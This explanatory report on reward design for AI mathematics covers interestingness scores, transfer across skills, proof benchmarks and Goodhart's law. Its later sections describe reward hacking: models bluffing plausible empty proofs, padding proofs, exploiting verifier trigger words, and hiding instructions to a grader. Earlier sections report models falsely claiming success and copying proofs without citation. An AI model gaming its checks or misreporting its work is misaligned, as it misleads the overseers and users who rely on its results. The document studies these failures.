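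For papers written in ordinary language, features of the statement were barely better than guessing (0.529), and the judge reached 0.669. Most of these papers don't state everything a proof depends on, so the most useful features aren't available.

### From predicting choices to maximizing a score

Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could start from the shared weights. To check that the score doesn't depend on hindsight, he reconstructed Mathlib's lists as they stood on four past dates and trained on those. Theorems people added over the following two and a half years had typically ranked at about the 88th percentile.

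This is good evidence that the score can help someone find interesting theorems in a library, but not that training a system to maximize it would produce them. Mathlib contains theorems that people thought worth formalizing, so the weights have not been tested on the endless conjunctions that a machine could produce. Even within Mathlib, an AUROC of 0.783 means that, on average, about 22 percent of the unmarked theorems in an area rank above a marked one.

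Gangloff ran a test that comes closer to what an exploring system would face. He took 1,467 theorems that people had singled out and had a language model write dull variants of each, such as special cases, weaker versions and routine generalizations. Without features that revealed the answer through the surrounding text, the score ranked the real theorem above its variants in 33 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent for random choice. This small advantage didn't carry over to kinds of variant that were missing from the training data, and for special cases the score ranked the variant above the real theorem.

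A system could also raise its score by changing the proof. If a dull theorem has a three-line proof, the system could instead prove it using unnecessary lemmas from topology, algebra and probability. The new proof is valid, longer, deeper and broader, so the score goes up even though the theorem hasn't changed. Scoring only the simplest proof would prevent this, but Barkeshli and colleagues note that no program can find the simplest proof in general. A designer would have to use the simplest one known so far.

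People chose the theorems in Mathlib without trying to raise Gangloff's score, so a long proof was usually a sign that the theorem was hard to reach. Once a system gets a reward for long proofs, their length may only show that it has learned to write them. (Whether any imperfect measure can survive this kind of pressure is a more general question.)

### Searching without a fixed objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary algorithms, object to fixed objectives altogether. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argue that an ambitious objective can mislead a search because the steps that lead to it often don't look like progress. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit may get stuck in a dead end next to the exit, while one rewarded for reaching new places gains no reward by staying there. They therefore proposed searching for novelty alone.

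Szemerédi's regularity lemma offers some support for rewarding what is interesting. Someone who scored it only as a step toward Szemerédi's theorem would not have predicted its later uses. A score fitted to past choices could miss such a result, because it favors work that resembles the mathematics people already value.

Searching for novelty works in a maze partly because a maze has a limited number of places. A system that searches for novel true statements can produce them indefinitely by joining old ones with "and", so it needs some way to tell which new statements matter. Lehman and Stanley seem to have recognized a similar need, since they later worked on OMNI (2024), a system that uses a language model to predict which new tasks people would find interesting. OMNI thus relies on a learned judge again, but uses it to choose the next task, not to define a final goal.

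*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes an essay by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, titled *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (2026). Litt imagines that superintelligent AI systems have built a library containing every possible proof, so no human could add a new one. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and start work at once, because their job is "to try to understand things".

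A reward that produces more theorems would be of no use in the library, but readers would badly need help deciding what to read. Gangloff's score might make a reasonable first catalogue. It wouldn't account for what a particular reader already understands or is trying to work out, so two readers with different questions would need to start in different places.

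## Whether training on checkable work improves the rest

A developer who can't write a reward for clarity or interest might not need one. If mathematical abilities improve together, training a model to get answers right will also make it better at proving, explaining and choosing problems, so a narrow reward is good enough. Otherwise, the model will be strong where a program can check its work and weak elsewhere. Silver and colleagues expected one reward to produce many abilities, while Tao expects that optimizing one or two goals of mathematics will leave the others behind.

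### One factor behind many tests

AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test) usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the median agreement between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor in benchmark scores. The first component is a weighted sum of a model's scores, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible across models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. In Epoch's data, the first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Its largest weights were all positive and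 fairly similar, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

But a strong first component can appear even when two abilities compete. Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Answers | Proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model A | 40 | 20 |
| Older model B | 20 | 40 |
| Newer model C | 90 | 70 |
| Newer model D | 70 | 90 |

In each generation, the model that is better at answers is worse at proofs. But the two newer models beat the two older ones on both tests, so the correlation r across all four models is 0.72. When two tests have equal variance, the first principal component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, or 86 percent here. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

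Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The second component, which was only borderline significant, is slight evidence for the contingent world. It is high for models that are good at carrying out computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and highest for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that work didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

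Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the same method to 39 models and points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not the number of them. By that standard, a model doesn't become general just by learning to do many things.

Epoch's analysis has a more basic limit for reward designers, because programs can score all twelve of the benchmarks with the largest weights in its first component. The analysis shows that checkable skills rise together, but not whether explanation or taste rises with them.

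### Training on mathematics and testing conversation

An experiment can show more because the researchers control the training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the reward. The reward came from either an answer check or a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was not given the correct answers.

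They tested each copy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers its responses to a reference model's, with a correction for length. These are the scores in percent:

| Training prompts | Reward | Competition problems | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
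| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many fields | Answer check | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with an answer check raised conversation scores by 25.6 points, 45 percent of the 56.9 points gained by training on conversation with the reward model. Training on conversation raised scores on competition problems by 7.6 points, 93 percent of the 8.2 points gained by answer-checked training. On the harder AIME problems, conversation training produced 61 percent of the gain from answer-checked training.

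More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model that another team trained with answer checks on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 percent on conversation. Changing only the reward didn't close it either, since the reward model added just 4.4 points on mathematics prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters mainly when good responses can differ in more than their final answer.

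The experiment supports the view that abilities can improve separately, but it tested conversation rather than mathematical explanation. The reward model also had an advantage because it had learned to predict preferences similar to those the judge applied. A second judge gave all the models lower scores but ranked them in the same order, with 21.9 percent for the copy trained on conversation and 8.9 percent for the one trained on checked mathematics.

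### From answers to Olympiad proofs

Writing proofs is a closer test of whether training on answers improves other mathematical skills. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs and are worth 7 points each. Each model attempted every problem four times, and judges with Olympiad experience graded the proofs.

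The best of 11 models averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven scored below 5 percent. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.0 points, although training with rewards for correct answers had brought R1-Zero to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME.

Some of the mistakes looked like habits from training that checks only final answers. Many models put a final answer in a box, as answer checkers require, even when the problem didn't ask for one. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly deduced that every even number was a solution, then boxed only the number 2. Models also tested a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, which often works when only the answer is graded. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues blame the boxing on training methods such as GRPO, but they didn't compare models trained with and without answer rewards.

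Models then improved quickly at proofs. In July 2025, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the following spring, GPT-5.5 was scoring 98 percent on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a project that keeps testing new models on new problems.

MathArena also has a test of honesty about research. Its team takes a claim from a recent paper, changes it so that it is false, and asks a model to prove it. The model passes if it says the claim is false or admits that it can't prove it. These are some of the scores in percent:

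| Model | Final answers | USAMO proofs | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |

Gemini beat GPT-5.4 on final answers but was 21 points behind on proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that the proof scores cover only six problems, too few to compare models reliably. The differences are even larger on the test of false claims, which has 87 problems. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect Olympiad proofs but failed that test most of the time.

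Models improved first at finding answers, then at writing proofs within a year or so. Supporters of a narrow reward can cite this order as evidence, but it doesn't show that the first improvement caused the second. Companies seldom publish the rewards behind their best models, and they may have closed the gap by rewarding proofs directly, as DeepSeek did with its trained grader.

### Unpublished research questions

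First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on questions from current research. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published the first batch in *First Proof*, ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had solved each one in about five pages or less but hadn't published the proofs, so a model couldn't find them online. They posted the solutions in encrypted form and made them readable about a week after releasing the questions.

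They didn't grade the responses or verify that the models had worked alone. In their own tests, the best public systems got one attempt per question and struggled with many of them. OpenAI also submitted solutions, but people had picked some of them from several attempts, and the company acknowledged that its process wasn't properly controlled.

The organizers ran the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked other mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They dropped two candidate problems after AI tests turned up results in the literature that nearly solved them. They then tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to write, check and revise a solution. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

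Thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a solution that they judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven right. One correct solution took a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author, Larry Guth, about two weeks of part-time work.

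The referees often complained that solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest ones. On a problem about Möbius bands, one system adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. The solution still passed. The organizers had told referees never to rank a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations, so the seven passes mainly measure correctness.

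For the third batch, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Systems could now lose points for wrong answers, a change meant to encourage them to admit failure. First Proof (2026) reports that a harness called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, two more than it had in the second batch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, two more than the company's older ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had in the second batch. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none.

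Writing and citation hadn't kept up. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses got negative average scores for exposition. This is the lopsided pattern that critics of a narrow reward predict. But ProofCouncil also runs mainly on Astra, and seven of its solutions had adequate citations. Some of Astra's weakness therefore came from how people used it, not from what it was able to do. (The extra work wasn't cheap: ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36.)

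FrontierMath is one of the hardest answer-checked tests. Every problem has a number or a formula as its answer, which Abouzaid and colleagues note makes the problems suitable for reinforcement learning as well as automatic grading. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

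This shows that current models can find checkable answers to extremely hard problems. The test gives no marks for justifying those answers, explaining them or crediting earlier work, so it doesn't show whether models can do these things. FrontierMath and First Proof use different problems, so the gap between 97.6 percent and seven out of ten doesn't directly measure how much harder proofs are.

### Better odds or new abilities

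Even on checkable problems, a higher score may not mean that a model has learned to solve anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) investigates this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

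$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. The base model solves each easy problem 40 percent of the time and each hard one 2 percent of the time. After training, the model solves each easy problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the hard ones.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
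| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does more than twice as well as the base model, but it falls behind when both get five. GRPO could cause such a loss. On a hard problem, every attempt in a group would usually fail, so GRPO would rarely reinforce the solutions the base model occasionally finds, while training on easy problems could make those solutions less likely.

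The 2025 paper reports this kind of crossing in real models, with base models producing correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 attempts. DeepSeekMath had reported a similar result, in which training made its model more reliable without raising pass@k. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since random guessing would find a given AIME answer within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. The researchers therefore checked some mathematical solutions by hand and used programming problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely.

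Later work suggests the limit isn't fixed. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved in models from three families. But the new ideas came from the teacher, so this is weaker evidence that a right-or-wrong reward can produce them.

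If answer rewards mostly make existing abilities more reliable, their effect on other skills will depend on what the base model has already learned. A model pretrained on many good proofs may start to write them after training on answers, but that training would do little to improve a model's explanations if its pretraining data contained few good ones.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) showed that gains from training can be misleading. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so nearly three-quarters of that gain didn't depend on whether the rewards were right. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

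One explanation is GRPO's 20 percent limit on each update. It restricts unlikely tokens, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Even random updates may therefore favor whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, this was reasoning that resembled computer code.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the test problems, which is known as contamination. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8 percent. The researchers then trained Qwen on calculation problems that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that the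 false rewards led the model to retrieve stored answers.

Contamination may not be the whole explanation, because another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that the effect depends on how much training the model has already had. Early versions barely improved with either correct or random rewards, while later ones improved with correct rewards. Some even later versions reached high accuracy with random rewards.

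These results also weaken the finding that conversation training improved mathematics almost as much as answer checks. Yin and colleagues used a newer Qwen model and the same MATH500 problems, but did not compare against random rewards. Their AIME results are less open to this objection because they included the 2026 exam, held after the model's release. Answer checks had a clearer advantage on AIME.

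### An experiment that would decide it

To find out how far answer-checked training spreads, researchers could start with a base model whose training data is public, so they can rule out leaked problems. They would train several copies with the same algorithm and computing budget. One would get rewards for correct answers, one would get random rewards, and others would get rewards for the skill in question, such as mathematicians' ratings of how well a proof explains its result. For each skill, they could then calculate

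$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{score with answer reward} - \text{score with random reward}}{\text{score with direct reward} - \text{score with random reward}}$$

Suppose the scores for exposition are 20 with random rewards, 30 with answer rewards and 60 with direct rewards. Answer rewards then produce 10 of the 40 points gained with direct rewards, so transfer is 25 percent, and a developer who cares about exposition should reward it directly. If transfer were close to 100 percent for proofs, exposition and choice of problems, rewarding only answers would be good enough.

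The test problems would have to be new, with experts grading the solutions blind, as in First Proof. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) suggests another source of problems, a collection of conjectures by human mathematicians that researchers can sample at random. Researchers should give each model one attempt and then many, to separate reliability from new ability, and repeat the experiment with a second family of models.

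Researchers can't yet run the whole experiment, because the direct comparison needs a good measure of every skill. They could run it now for proofs and probably for exposition, but Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

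## Whether an imperfect measure survives optimization

Every measure described so far makes mistakes. Answer checkers reject correct notation, graders accept proofs with gaps, and scores for interest can favor padding. Researchers disagree about how much this matters once a model trains on the measure. Some expect a mostly accurate verifier to train the model mostly well, because good work still earns more reward than bad work on average. Others expect the model to learn to exploit the mistakes, because training makes whatever earns reward more common. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes *An imperfect verifier is good enough* and *Noisy data is destructive to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Both papers report experiments, but on different kinds of mistake.

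### Four ways a measure can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a grader's score for a proof is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for this case. If quality and error have equal variance, proofs that score 4 points above the mean are, on average, only 2 points better than the mean. The scores overstate how good these proofs are, but proofs with higher scores are still better on average. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to deal with, since a designer who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for it.

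Extremal Goodhart happens when training pushes the policy beyond the range in which the measure worked. Among proofs of ordinary length, the longer ones may be more complete, so a reward model learns to favor length. The policy then pads its proofs until they are far longer than any in the reward model's training data.

In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal only because a third factor causes both. For example, careful authors may both check their steps and number their equations, so numbered equations would be a sign of a correct proof. But numbering the equations in a wrong proof doesn't make it correct.

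Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that games the measure, such as a policy that hides instructions to the grader in its proof.

The damage an error does also depends on its size. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

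In an invented example, the true quality of a model's proofs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A grader scores each proof at its true quality, except that it adds 10 points to one in a thousand at random. We generate some proofs and keep the one with the highest score.

| Proofs generated | Chance that the winner has a false bonus | Winner's average quality | With a perfect grader |
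| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.5 | 3.9 |

The grader works almost perfectly with 100 proofs, but with 10,000, the proof it scores highest is about as good as the best of eight. If the grader gave its false bonuses only to bad proofs, the highest-scoring proof in a large batch would usually be a bad one.

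### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe no matter how a system optimized them. Let J₁ be a policy's average true reward and J₂ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

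A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where every small change to a policy's probabilities gives another policy in the set. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies in the same order, unless one gives every policy the same value. So a proxy that leaves out even something minor is almost always hackable.

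They illustrate the problem with a robot that cleans three rooms, but a mathematics paper works just as well. Suppose the true reward is one point each for a proof, a worked example and an explanation, and the proxy ignores the explanation. If policies either always or never include each item, the proxy is safe, because a change that gains a point on the proxy can lose at most one point for the explanation, so the true reward doesn't fall.

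A policy can also include each element with some probability. Policy A includes a proof 90 percent of the time and never includes anything else, so it gets 0.9 from both rewards. Policy B always includes an explanation and nothing else, so it gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The theorem is strict because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two of these sums rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one and lower the other. Restricting attention to policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because they still include an open set of policies. A finite list of policies can have a safe proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*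 (2026) adds in a correction. But ordinary training adjusts probabilities continuously, so it isn't limited to a finite list.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues partly agree, noting that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition counts any behavior that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, though no robot would come across that while learning to wash dishes. They cite experiments in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Given the theorem, designers can't expect a guarantee, so they need experiments to measure how often hacking happens.

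### Over-optimization curves from 2022

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score as optimization continued.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

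$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for generating n responses and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. In both formulas the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

For the best of n responses, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000 that is about 5.9, so d is 2.43. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25 purely for illustration, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The peak, 1.00, comes at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147. At n = 60,000 the score falls to 0.66. (Gao and colleagues really did test 60,000, after choosing the formula from data up to 1,000, and its prediction held.)

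Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline less severe. Penalizing distance from the initial policy did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so the penalty acted only like early stopping. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

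A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline.

These experiments used GPT-3 models and general instructions, so the exact curves may have little bearing on a modern mathematics model. But their shape explains how a developer can see real improvement for a while and then lose it without any sign of it in the reward.

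### A hard problem and a 5 percent error rate

A model has more incentive to exploit a verifier's errors on hard mathematics problems. Suppose a model that honestly tries to prove a theorem succeeds 2 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 95 percent of correct proofs. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. If the verifier also accepts 5 percent of empty but plausible arguments, writing those earns an average of 0.05, more than two and a half times as much.

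The verifier's error rates stay the same in this table, and only the difficulty of the problems changes:

| Chance that honest effort succeeds | Reward for honest effort | Reward for bluffing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 5.3% | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.05 |

If a policy tries honestly in half its attempts at the 2 percent problem and bluffs in the other half, 72 percent of the attempts the verifier accepts will be bluffs. GRPO will then mostly reinforce bluffing.

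A fixed error rate therefore matters more as problems get harder. A verifier that is good enough for school competitions can be a bad reward for research problems, even if its error rate is the same. If problems are ten times harder, a designer has to make bluffing succeed a tenth as often to keep honest effort more rewarding.

This calculation assumes that the verifier rejects every honest attempt that fails. If it accepted 5 percent of those too, honest effort would earn 0.019 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068, which is more than bluffing earns. Bluffing earns more only if the verifier accepts fewer than about 3.2 percent of honest failures. The rate could plausibly be that low, because an honest attempt may state its gap or leave it visible, while a bluff hides it.

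A proof assistant gives no reward for an empty argument, so honest effort remains the better strategy however hard the problem is. The remaining risk is that the formal statements are flawed. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that recorded 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

### Random and systematic errors

The two versions of the bluffing example differ in whether the error is random or systematic. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is equally likely for all correct responses and equally likely for all wrong ones. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce that property, but it cannot make a random error more likely.

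If a verifier's errors are random, with a false positive rate FP and a false negative rate FN, a correct response earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

GRPO compares attempts with each other, so this difference determines the direction of learning. With both rates at 5 percent, J is 0.90, and training still favors correct work, but the signal is weaker. If J is 0, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favors wrong answers.

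Experiments in the survey show that training can withstand a lot of random error. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Qwen models may have memorized some of these problems, but the reward probably did matter, because the model stopped learning when 50 percent of the rewards were reversed and J was 0. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

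Systematic errors can do far more damage. In one experiment, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker. When the checker instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. But the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This may be because, as in the bluffing calculation, solving easy arithmetic honestly can earn more than 0.5. Honest attempts at research problems succeed much less often, so a trigger that worked half the time would create a strong incentive to use it.

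A policy can't exploit every systematic error. For example, it can't change the wrong answers in an answer key. When researchers replaced 10 percent of the correct reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points. When they replaced all of them, it fell by 9.8 points, which is a serious loss but not a collapse.

So the optimists are mostly right about random errors, and the pessimists are right about errors a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. A verifier that is 99 percent accurate may be worse for training than one that is 80 percent accurate, if a policy can reliably trigger the 1 percent of cases it gets wrong.

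### Rising reward and falling correctness

Three papers from 2026 looked at how this happens during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the reward rises while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses it accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

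$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are wrong.

Suppose p is 0.5 and rises by 0.01 per step, while q is 0.2 and rises by 0.02. The gain is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and the loss is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010. The reward increases, but the share of correct responses falls by about 0.002 per step.

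Accepted errors can be self-reinforcing, because the more often a policy produces them, the more they contribute to the next update. In a small simulation, the effect on correctness depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10 percent, correctness rose with the reward. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer can't detect such errors from the training record alone. The verifier's verdicts in that record would be the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong, so collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help. The developer needs outside information from audits that reveal whether an accepted response is correct.

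The correction uses the audits to make known errors less likely, but it makes only changes that don't affect the growth in acceptance. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so any probability that wrong accepted responses lose this way goes to correct ones.

They tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct, and 95.2 percent were correct when only a quarter of the accepted responses were audited.

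These figures are impressive, but they come from a task designed to have one obvious trick, so an audit that catches one copied hint also helps against other copied hints. Errors in proofs are more varied, so auditing one may not help much with the next, and the human auditors could also be wrong.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied more realistic errors, in medicine and science rather than mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On responses the model wrote before this training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria in both fields.

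Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the policy's judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent new gains were undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

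The panel is made up of models, so it could miss the same flaws the judges miss, but a separate medical benchmark gave similar results. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of the cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response that met only one. A mathematical equivalent would be giving full credit for "proves that the sequence is bounded and eventually repeats" to a proof that shows only that the sequence is bounded.

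A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. Gupta and Joshi report that, even with the strong judge, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained model's responses were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually correct, concise and relevant. A reward for proofs could have the same problem if its rubric listed every step a proof should contain but had no criterion for readability.

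### Verifiers that are too generous

In both of those papers, the harmful errors were wrong acceptances. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares generous errors with other kinds in a setting where the true reward can be computed exactly. A model has to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. The rules use ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a program can work out which features determined the decision. The true reward is highest for an explanation that cites exactly those features.

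A 4-billion-parameter model with a true score of 0.73 was trained for 150 steps with each of several verifiers. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Its fault | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Outdated | Uses a version of the rules with one missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language-model judge | Slightly too strict | 0.87 |
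| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
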